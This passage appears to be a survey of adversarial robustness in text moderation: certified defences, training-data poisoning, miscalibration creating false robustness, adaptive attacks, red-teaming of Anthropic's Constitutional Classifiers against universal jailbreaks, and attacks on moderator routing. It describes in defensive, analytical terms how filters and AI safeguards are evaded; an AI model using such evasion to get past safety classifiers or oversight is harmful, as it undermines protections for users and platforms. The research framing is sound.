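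| Dataset | Average words | Clean accuracy, ordinary (%) | Clean accuracy, smoothed (%) | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 |

Spam emails and film reviews are about the same length, but the certificates for spam cover three times as many edits. A spam message probably contains many signs that it is spam, while a review's verdict may depend on a few words. Deleting 95% of the words in spam emails raised the median certificate to ten edits with no further loss of accuracy. Deleting 99% raised it to 25 edits but reduced accuracy to 84.2%.

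The method needed 1,000 copies of each text for the label and 4,000 for the certificate, but it ran about three times as fast as RanMASK because the copies were shortened. A platform could skip the certificates for most messages, but it would still have to classify many copies of each one, because the guarantee applies to the vote over those copies, not to the model alone.

### Certificates for language models

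Recent work has refined smoothing and applied it to larger systems. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the deletion rate to the length of the text, and *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect models that rank search results. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models.

Models that write replies pose an extra problem, because there is no fixed list of labels to vote on and two differently worded replies may be equally acceptable. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that sorts the replies into categories, such as harmful and harmless, and counts the votes for each category. The guarantee is only as meaningful as the classifier's categorisations. The paper also notes that certificates usually need tens to hundreds of thousands of copies of each input, which is impractical for large models, and calculates how much protection remains with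 fewer copies.

Some certificates for language models cover random changes to a prompt rather than attacks. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning shift the outputs of the model's components in a consistent direction, and that correcting this shift, without retraining, lets more inputs receive certificates. This protection is weaker than a certificate against an attacker, who would choose the most damaging change. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certification suits individual components best and remains difficult for a whole system that follows instructions and generates text.

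### Averaging over rewritten texts

Chai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that ARHOCD's averaging detects a harmful text, and the bound rises with the number of rephrasings. They assume that the rephrasings keep the meaning, and that the detector was right about the unaltered text and is usually right about varied wordings.

Averaging a detector's scores for a message and its rephrasings catches a disguised insult only if the detector scores the rephrasings high enough. Suppose the insult scores 0.1, its rephrasings score 0.7 on average, and the threshold is 0.5. The overall mean is 0.4 with one rephrasing and 0.55 with three, and it approaches 0.7 as more are added. If the rephrasings score only 0.4 on average, the overall mean stays below the threshold however many are added.

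Chai and colleagues review earlier studies that give mixed support for the assumption about the detector. In one, a language model's rephrasings misled a BERT misinformation detector only 15.7% of the time. In another, texts written by a prompted language model misled HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive posts, 90.7% of the time. The researchers in the second study were trying to fool the detector, while ARHOCD asks for faithful rephrasings, so the 90.7% figure probably overstates the risk. Still, rewording hate speech with a language model doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognise it.

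The assumption about meaning is reasonable for a plain insult with a few misspellings, but weaker for a threat that the language model softens. A writer who knows about the rephrasing step could also search for a message whose rephrasings all score low. The bound gives a probability of success under certain conditions and doesn't rule out any particular alteration, so it is not a certificate.

### Poisoned training data

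An attacker can also tamper with a filter's training data, which is called poisoning. For instance, someone might submit many abusive comments labelled as harmless so that the next version of the filter learns to accept a certain phrase. The attacker then doesn't need to disguise later messages. Certificates against altered inputs and the defence against poisoning each protect against only one of these two kinds of attack.

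A defence that Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020 splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Each training item reaches only one model, so a poisoned item can change only one vote. If 20 models vote 15 to 5, four poisoned items can at worst make the vote 11 to 9, which leaves the result unchanged, but a fifth could produce a tie. In general, *k* poisoned items can't change the result if the winner leads by at least 2*k* + 1 votes.

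*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this to models that write text one token at a time. It distinguishes a guarantee that the output won't change from a guarantee that it won't become a particular harmful output. Suppose 21 models vote on the next token, with 13 votes for A, 6 for B and 2 for a harmful token, C. Four poisoned items could move enough votes from A to make B win, but making C win would take six. The second kind of guarantee therefore often holds against more poisoned items, and it matters more when many wordings are harmless.

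Ghitu and Wicker certified more than 90% of sequences of at least 20 tokens against an attacker using nine poisoned items to produce a chosen harmful output. In practical tests, voting among the models also cut the success rate of hidden-trigger attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is the computation needed to run every model for each reply. Training only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee.

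### Guarantees and real evasion

A certificate's advantage over a benchmark score is that a better attack can't overturn it. No future search program can reduce the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' network below 74.2% on those reviews if it uses only the permitted substitutions. Real writers have no reason to limit themselves to those substitutions, and Huang and colleagues state that paraphrases fall outside the changes they certify.

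Even certificates that allow any substitute word cover few paraphrases. Turning "Your cooking is dreadful and you should give up" into "Given how dreadful your cooking is, giving up would be wise" takes nine word edits, as many as there are words in the original. The median certificate for AG News covers two edits. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested RanMASK on AG News against MAYA, an attack that can rewrite whole phrases, and accuracy fell to 19.8%. Zeng and colleagues had measured 55.1% accuracy under TextFooler.

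Certificates partly cover coded language. Replacing a known slur with a coded one is a single edit, so a certificate for the original comment would cover it if the certificate allowed any substitute. But a certificate only preserves the label the classifier already gives, and someone who writes in code from the start may never produce a version that the classifier recognises as abusive.

A guarantee can also cover edits that should change the label. If a film review's label is certified against any two word edits, inserting "not" can't change it, even when that reverses the reviewer's opinion. Certificates limited to synonyms mostly avoid this problem, but they depend on the synonym list.

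Certificates may be most useful for deciding which messages a person should read. Suppose a smoothed filter labels an email harmless and certifies that label for up to three edits. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, the sender can't have produced the email by making three or fewer edits to a message the filter would have blocked. If the label isn't certified for even one edit, there is no such guarantee, and the operator could send the email to a moderator. This would suit long emails better than short comments, where even the best certificates cover only a couple of words.

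## Whether measured robustness survives stronger tests

Certificates cover only small edits, so researchers usually test a promising defence by attacking it again with a better search. Some defences then lose most of their apparent robustness because they had made successful attacks harder to find without improving the model's decisions.

### Overconfident models

Most automated attacks keep an edit if it lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, so they need that confidence to change as they make progress. A model with two labels computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. If the logit for the correct label is larger by a gap *g*, the probability of that label is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), and the decision changes when *g* falls below zero.

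Suppose a comment's gap in favour of "toxic" is 20, and replacing one word reduces it to 17. The edit covers 15% of the distance to the decision boundary, but the probability of "toxic" falls by only about 4 in 100 million, from 0.999999998 to 0.99999996. Computers often store numbers just below 1 in steps of about 6 in 100 million, so rounding may hide or distort the change. The search detects almost no progress and may discard the edit, although the decision boundary has not moved.

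In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this effect in DeBERTa classifiers of film-review snippets. They divided a trained model's logits by a temperature far below 1, which widened the gaps between them. The larger logit stayed larger, so the model labelled every text as before and remained vulnerable to the same adversarial examples. Its accuracy under TextFooler nevertheless rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

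A tester can expose this illusion of robustness by recalibrating the model. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The tester uses labelled texts to find the temperature that brings the model closest to this standard. For an overconfident model, that temperature is above 1. Dividing by a temperature of 10 reduces the gaps of 20 and 17 to 2 and 1.7, so the edit lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.85, which a search can easily detect. The tester attacks the rescaled copy, then gives the resulting texts to the original model.

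The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, before and after this correction. An ordinary model scores 17.8% under TextFooler and 20.1% under DeepWordBug.

| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, confidence raised | 54.4 | 17.8 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
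| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.7 |
| ASCC, normalised gradients | 54.3 | 15.1 | 67.4 | 26.8 |

The last three rows show that developers can cause the problem by accident. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation while studying a form of adversarial training that had looked promising for images. Normalisation rescales the gradient to a fixed length, so the training steps do not shrink as the model's errors do. This probably lets the logits keep growing. Under TextFooler, PGD scored 58.0% with normalisation and 19.9% without it, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was false. PGD's smaller benefit against DeepWordBug did survive recalibration.

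Extreme underconfidence can also stall an attack's search, because every probability stays close to 50%. Ordinary recalibration barely helped the attack against such a model. Raina and colleagues therefore searched directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best, which cut accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.2% to 22.0%. Searching for the temperature takes many more queries, which an operator might notice.

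An attacker can recalibrate a model only if the service reveals its logits or very precise probabilities. Otherwise, the attacker could craft texts against an ordinary model and send them to the overconfident one. In the paper's tests, this lowered the overconfident model's accuracy, though less than recalibration did. Overconfidence may therefore slow some real attackers, but it does not make the model more robust.

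### Training at high temperature

Raina and colleagues also proposed a defence that divides the logits by a temperature during training. At a temperature of 200, a gap of 20 between two logits shrinks to 0.1, and the probability of the favoured class falls from almost 1 to 0.52. The loss therefore stays high, and training keeps pushing the logits apart long after an ordinary model would have converged.

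Wider gaps alone would recreate the illusion of robustness, since recalibration would shrink them again. Raina and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of high-temperature training after recalibration. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Rescaling a finished model changes its confidence but not its decisions, whereas training at high temperature changes its parameters and can therefore change its decisions. The paper suggests that the model's response becomes smoother, but leaves a full explanation to later work.

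High temperature also improved adversarially trained models. With ASCC, for example, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 15.1% to 27.4%. The one exception was a model trained on texts altered by DeepWordBug, which became slightly worse against DeepWordBug and better against the other attacks. These gains are real but modest. Wang and Lin measured much larger gains for temperature-scaled training, but they ran the attacks on default settings, and those gains may partly reflect the attacks' search stalling.

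### How long the attacker searches

A small attack budget can make a defence look more robust than it is. In an appendix, Tamber and colleagues compared an ordinary retriever with one trained heavily against simple edits. They attacked both with a search that could score about 8,000 versions of a text and a larger one that could score about 131,000. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

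| Retriever | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2 | 99.7 |
| Trained against simple edits | 9.3 | 78.0 |

Adversarial training seems to prevent 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with the smaller search, but it prevents 22% with the larger one. The model and the type of edit are the same in both tests.

Each result is accurate for a different kind of attacker. Even in the larger search, training made attacks harder, raising the average number of steps from 63 to 263. Someone posting on a live website could hardly submit 8,000 versions of an insult without attracting attention, but someone with a private copy of the filter could try 131,000 overnight. A single success rate can't describe both situations, so it would help if researchers reported success rates for several limits on the number of attempts.

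### Randomness

Some defences, such as dynamic attention and the random heads of Le and colleagues, make the model's score vary between identical queries. This makes it harder for an attacker to search for effective edits, but it does not protect the model against edits that make it wrong on average.

Suppose an edit lowers a comment's average toxicity score by 0.02, while the defence's randomness has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who compares one score from before the edit with one from after it will see a drop only about 56% of the time. Averaging 100 scores before and 100 after raises this to about 92%, but it takes 200 queries, where 2 would be enough without the randomness.

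*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven depended on hiding useful gradients through randomness, operations that have no gradient, or computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Averaging over the randomness and approximating the missing gradients defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the attacker limits specified for each defence. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

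The paper also listed warning signs of hidden gradients, such as a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, or an attacker sometimes failing even when allowed to change the image without limit. Developers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that their absence isn't proof, because the list doesn't cover every way of hiding a gradient.

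Text gives randomised defences some advantages that images do not. An attacker can average an image's gradient over several runs and then adjust every pixel at once, but a black-box attacker on text has to compare separate words and repeat each comparison many times. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) adapted the averaging method to attack randomised text defences, and *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* tested it on a defence that adds noise to the model's internal representations. Versions of TextFooler and TextBugger that averaged their results did worse than the ordinary versions because they ran out of queries. They did reduce the model's accuracy when allowed ten times as many queries.

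The second paper concludes that averaging is of limited practical use against its defence. That is reasonable if a service strictly limits queries, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who has a copy of the model, for whom a tenfold increase in queries may mean only a longer wait. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because the defender does the averaging, and its certificates hold even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

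*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models, including some based on training and some on filtering. None withstood attackers who adapted to it, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one. Testing can't show this, but it can measure how much effort skilled and motivated people need to break a defence. The strongest evidence that a defence can withstand attack comes from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude chatbots against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

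The developers first write a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates example prompts and replies for each kind. The developers then add translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on these examples checks the user's prompt. Another checks the chatbot's reply as it appears and can cut it off.

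The tests looked for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a field. Anthropic reasons that a person without expertise would need many reliable answers to carry out a complex process. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a simplified calculation in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If all ten steps of a process need detailed answers, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which would not hold for a universal jailbreak.

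In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. They tried to get ten forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten, though nine succeeded on more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product.

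Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved version refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model, a difference that could be due to chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers. This test was weaker than the first because the prompts did not adapt to the system's answers.

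In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. According to its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people passed the first of eight levels, and nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four people passed all eight in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. The conditions favoured them because they could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update a live system after an attack.

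### The 2026 successor

The sequel to *Constitutional Classifiers* replaced the two separate classifiers with one that judges each reply together with its prompt. This improved robustness but required more computation, so the developers divided the work into two stages. In the final version, a probe of Claude's internal representations screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

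The next table compares the versions. A high-risk failure is a method that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts | Relative computation | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
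| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They had found none in the earlier two-stage version either, but experts working outside the reward programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Failing to find a universal jailbreak in one test therefore doesn't mean that none exists.

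The differences in failure rates are also less certain than they look. If the final version were as easy to break as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, with about a 12% chance of producing at most one. The result suggests an improvement over the oldest version but provides almost no evidence about whether the final version is more robust than the middle two. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Testers of the last two versions received sample questions and larger maximum rewards, which may have made those versions look weaker by comparison.

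The reductions in computation and refusals are much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run one of its larger models. The final version refused 0.05% of traffic during a month-long trial alongside the live service. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but a later version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only part of the drop.

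### What it means to break a defence

The tester who found the final version's one high-risk failure reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. A determined expert might therefore break the system in a week, even though nearly everyone else who tries fails. A report that gives only one of these findings is misleading.

The average time or money attackers spend per success, including what they spend on failures, measures how well a defence works against them as a group. In the public test, this was about 925 hours for each person who passed all eight levels. The average is useful for spam or insults, where a single message does limited harm and most senders soon give up. Time to first success, which measures how long a defence holds against its best attackers, matters more for weapons, where one success could be disastrous.

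Neither measure means much without the false-positive rate at the same settings, because a developer can improve both by refusing more requests. Tests should therefore compare defences at equal false-positive rates, or show how robustness changes with the threshold.

Attacks can also take much less effort after the first success. If an expert publishes a working method, other people can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The protection ordinary users get therefore depends partly on how quickly failures are detected and repaired, which a test with fixed classifiers doesn't measure. However, a successful attack may be less useful than it seems, because it can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two methods of the kind that worked against the older classifiers cut Claude's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

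Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers should not count a defence as secure if a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it. That standard is sensible for a claim of security, especially where one failure would be catastrophic, but too strict for deciding whether to install a comment filter, because most people who post insults won't use a day of computing time on one message. Published tests of text classifiers rarely give an operator enough information for that decision, because they usually report the share of texts that a program eventually altered successfully, but not how that share grew with the number of queries or how many harmless messages the filter blocked at the same threshold.

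## Studies of moderators working with a classifier

Platforms that employ moderators usually use the classifier's score to choose which posts the moderators read. An attacker who lowers a post's score can therefore change its label and also keep it away from moderators who would recognise it.

### How a review band works

A common arrangement uses two thresholds. The platform removes posts that score above the upper threshold, publishes those below the lower one, and sends those in between, the review band, to moderators. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them harmful, its moderators can review 20,000, and it sets the review band from 0.4 to 0.9. The table gives invented figures that fit these limits.

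| Score | Harmless posts | Harmful posts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 4,000 | removed automatically |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 15,500 | 4,500 | a moderator decides |
| Below 0.4 | 974,000 | 1,500 | published |

If the moderators make no mistakes, the platform removes 8,500 of the 10,000 harmful posts, along with 500 harmless ones.

A harmful post that scores 0.7 goes to a moderator, who removes it. If the writer rewords it so that it scores 0.2, the platform publishes it without review. If the writers of 2,000 harmful posts in the band all do this, the number of harmful posts that get through rises from 1,500 to 3,500. The queue shrinks to 18,000 and the moderators are as accurate as before, so a manager who looked only at the queue might conclude that abuse had declined.

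The review band still makes evasion harder. Benchmark attacks usually stop as soon as the label changes, so many texts produced against a single threshold of 0.5 would presumably score just below it and fall within the band. To avoid review, an attacker has to bring the score below 0.4, which may take more edits and queries.

Random audits can reveal the attack. If moderators also read 1,000 randomly chosen posts a day from those scoring below 0.4, they would find about 11 harmful posts a week before the attack and 25 a week after it. The increase is enough to suggest a problem, and the posts they find provide a few examples for retraining, but the audit would remove almost none of the 24,500 harmful posts published that week.

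User reports lead moderators to posts, whatever score the classifier gave them. However, someone has to see a post before reporting it, and a post that appears among people who approve of it may go unreported. Moderators also spend time reviewing reported posts that break no rule.

### When a review is worth its cost

A deferral rule decides which posts go to a person. In its simplest form, the system hands over a decision when

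*h* + *c* < *m*

where *m* is the probability that the model is wrong, *h* is the probability that the person would be wrong, and *c* is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error.

If *h* is 0.08 and *c* is 0.15, a review is worthwhile when the model has more than a 23% chance of being wrong. With well-calibrated scores, a post that scores 0.7 has a 30% chance of being harmless, so it goes to a moderator. One that scores 0.2 has a 20% chance of being harmful, so the platform publishes it. These values give a review band from 0.23 to 0.77. A platform that considers a wrongful removal worse than a missed post would shift the band upwards, for example to between 0.4 and 0.9 if it considers the removal four times as bad.

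The rule fails on the reworded post because the post's score of 0.2 implies only a 20% chance that publishing it would be an error. The post is harmful, so publishing it is certain to be an error.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) applied cost-based deferral to language models that moderate content. They trained a small model to predict whether each decision was correct. This predictor used the probabilities the language model gave its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had reported that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so even a perfect reviewer is worth consulting only when the language model is more likely to be wrong than right.

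One test used about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong. The trained predictor sent 148 decisions to review, compared with 331 for the best simple rule, which used the gap in probability between the two most probable answers. Bachar and colleagues report that this cut the expected cost by 71%, from $132 to $38.

The total cost also includes a charge for each missed error, minus a saving for each error caught. The published accuracy scores imply that the predictor caught about 105 of the 150 errors. Adding the price of 148 reviews to that of 45 missed errors gives roughly $120 to $130. The simple rule would cost more than $200, and trusting the model every time would cost $127. The predictor was therefore much cheaper than the simple rule, but at these prices review saved little or nothing compared with trusting the model. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the same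 decisions would cost about $51. The predictor's advantage was less consistent on short videos than on text.

### Reviewing the cases a model is unsure about

Platforms commonly send moderators the posts with the highest toxicity scores. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares this with sending the posts the model is least sure about. It measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a post is toxic. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.21 when *p* is 0.7, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99.

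A model can be uncertain because people disagree about a comment, or because the comment contains something rare in its training data, such as a new word or a misspelling. A single network's score may not show that a comment is unfamiliar, so some methods average *p* over several versions of the model. If five networks score a comment with a strange spelling 0.9 and five score it 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the comment goes to review even though each network's own score was far from 0.5.

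The experiment trained BERT classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments and tested them on further Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. The share of comments that went to review ranged from 0.1% to 20%. The gain from review follows a simple formula:

combined accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments the model had misjudged

For example, if a model is 96% accurate and moderators review 2% of comments, half of which the model misjudged, combined accuracy rises to 97%.

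In the best cases, reviewing uncertain comments increased the share of reviews that corrected an error by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review strategy improved the whole system more than any change of model. When moderators could review a large share of comments, choosing comments by toxicity corrected more errors per review, but choosing by uncertainty still gave the better overall system.

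Kivlichan and colleagues simulated a moderator who is always right, so their results measure how well each strategy chooses comments, not how well people judge them. They also didn't attack the classifiers. Review corrects errors that the model is unsure about, but an attacker who keeps editing after the label changes can turn an uncertain error into a confident one that review misses. In models as overconfident as those that Raina and colleagues built, nearly every score lies close to 0 or 1, so a review band between 0.4 and 0.9 would be almost empty.

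A classifier can also be confidently wrong when no one is attacking it. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that it may rely on particular words or dialects and confidently misjudge a reclaimed slur or a reply that condemns abuse. Their uncertainty estimates were somewhat less reliable on the news comments than on those from Wikipedia.

A classifier's scores can be useful for ordering a moderation queue even when they are too inaccurate for automatic decisions. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a representative sample of tweets in eight languages. No threshold caught most of the hate speech without also flagging many harmless tweets. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Since 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, a moderator who read that top group would find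 roughly one hateful tweet in every 22. That is about 15 times the rate from reading tweets at random, though the moderator would still miss the other half of the hateful tweets.

### Attacks on the routing itself

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attacks on the decision about who should judge a case. In their setting, developers train a model and choose a group of experts, who may be people or other models. They then train a router to send each case to the model or expert with the lowest expected loss, which includes both errors and a penalty for consulting an expert.

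An attacker can alter a case so that it goes to a less suitable judge or to a particular one. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose business partner is one of the experts and earns a fee for every case. Attackers can also overload an expert. On the example platform, 20,000 extra harmless posts written to score 0.6 would double the queue. The moderators could then read only half of it, and if they chose posts at random, half of the harmful posts in the band would go unread.

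The paper's defence, SARD, is a form of adversarial training for the router. For each possible destination, it considers the small alteration that would most disrupt routing, and trains the router to choose well despite these alterations. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the training loss also leads to the best routing under attack. They report that SARD resisted their attacks in classification and regression tasks.

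The theory covers small shifts in a numerical input, so it gives no guarantee about paraphrases, which can move a text a long way in embedding space. It also treats the experts as fixed, so a robust router wouldn't correct a moderator's mistakes. The main lesson for text moderation is that developers should test the routing rule under attack as well as the classifier. Many platforms use the same score to classify text and to route it, so one edit can defeat both.

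### Deciding in advance where to trust the model

In conditional delegation, people decide before deployment which kinds of cases a model may handle. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this with keywords in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). A moderator might search for "idiot", read some of the results, and decide that the model judges such comments well. From then on, the system reports a comment if it contains "idiot" and the model predicts that it is toxic. Reddit's AutoModerator, by contrast, lets moderators write rules that report every comment containing a given word.

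Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers and asked each to write at least ten rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which didn't. Within each half, one group wrote AutoModerator-style rules without the model. The others saw the model's predictions alone, the predictions with the words behind them highlighted, or the highlighted predictions plus a list of the words the model relied on most.

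On both datasets, adding the rules to the model gave higher precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic, than the model alone. The combination also beat the rules written without the model on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was much less accurate there and some slurs were reliable signs of abuse by themselves.

The explanations helped people write rules faster, but not better. Participants who saw the list of important words wrote more rules per minute than those who saw only predictions, largely by copying words from the list. On Reddit, their rules as a set were less precise than those of people who saw only predictions or worked without the model. The list included a common swear word that often appears in harmless Reddit comments.

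This method suits a team that wants few false alarms, but it gives little protection against evasion. A keyword rule for "stupid" doesn't cover "stuipd", so the rule misses the comment even if the model would have recognised the misspelled word. In the experiment, comments outside the rules received no action, and Lai and colleagues didn't measure how many of them were toxic. A safer design would send comments outside the rules to a person, as far as review capacity allows.

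### Whether readers see through altered text

Human review is useful against attacks only if moderators recognise altered texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts from nine word-substitution attacks. The texts were English reviews of films and services, of at most 50 words each, and all the altered ones had fooled a classifier. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. The table shows some of the results in percent.

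| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 21.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 |

Readers disagreed with the original label on 28% of altered texts and 11% of unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the 28. On texts altered by CLARE, which uses a language model to suggest replacements, readers did little better than guessing, so CLARE had probably changed the meaning of many of them.

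TextFooler did well on this measure, although Morris and colleagues had found that most of its successes broke stricter rules on meaning and grammar. The two findings are compatible because a substitution can distort a review and still leave it clearly negative. Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning, and TextFooler's scored only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4.

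The suspicion figures probably overstate how often a moderator would notice tampering, because the questionnaire explained computer alteration at the start and asked about it for each text. Even so, when participants suspected a text, they identified only 45% of its altered words. They suspected texts with unclear meaning much more often than texts with clear meaning, but suspected texts with apparent grammar errors less often than texts without them. However, a moderator who understands an insult can remove it without noticing the tampering.

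### Substitutions chosen by people

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people disguise text more skilfully than programs do. The researchers asked 43 crowdworkers to alter film reviews so that a RoBERTa classifier misjudged them. The crowdworkers could only replace single words, and had to keep the meaning and grammar intact. A web page highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and showed its new score after every attempt. Other people then rated the altered reviews alongside those produced by four attack programs.

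| Attacker | Changed the classifier's label (%) | Successful texts that kept their sentiment (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 292.8 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2 | 86 | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 515.2 |
| SememePSO | 100 | 82 | 140,956 |

The query averages cover successful texts that kept their sentiment, and the figure for people excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that people produced a valid adversarial example for about 28% of reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler. Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between the successful texts that people wrote and those that any of the programs generated.

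People needed far fewer attempts, which matters if a service limits queries or monitors repeated submissions. But they were slow, taking almost two hours on average for four reviews. The restriction to single words also limited their success. In a preparatory task where they could write a misleading review freely, they fooled the classifier 80% of the time. Someone posting abuse has that freedom, so the 48.8% figure probably underestimates what people can do.

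Together with the survey, these results mean that benchmark scores overstate the threat to a platform where people read the altered messages, because some no longer say what the attacker intended and others look suspicious. Human review gives no protection against messages that nobody reads. If only 20% of disguised insults reach the review band and moderators recognise 90% of those, they remove 18% of the total. Recognising every insult they see would raise this to 20%, while doubling the share that reaches them would raise it to 36%.

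### Advice from a model

Moderators often see a classifier's score or label beside the post. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It could be particularly harmful under attack, because a disguised insult may get a misleadingly low score. Measuring it requires comparing people's answers with and without the classifier's advice on posts the classifier gets wrong.

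Studies of moderation with language models more often report overall accuracy. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 crowdworkers to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Participants always saw how one demographic group of annotators had rated the conversation, and the majority rating of all annotators counted as the correct answer. Each participant judged some conversations with no further help and others with each of three kinds of assistance.

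Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 48.2% with a strong model's prediction added, which is not a meaningful difference. With the paper's own method, they were right 60.9% of the time. This method trains a language model to point out features of the conversation that the initial rating seems to have missed, and rewards it only for features that would help someone who already knows the rating.

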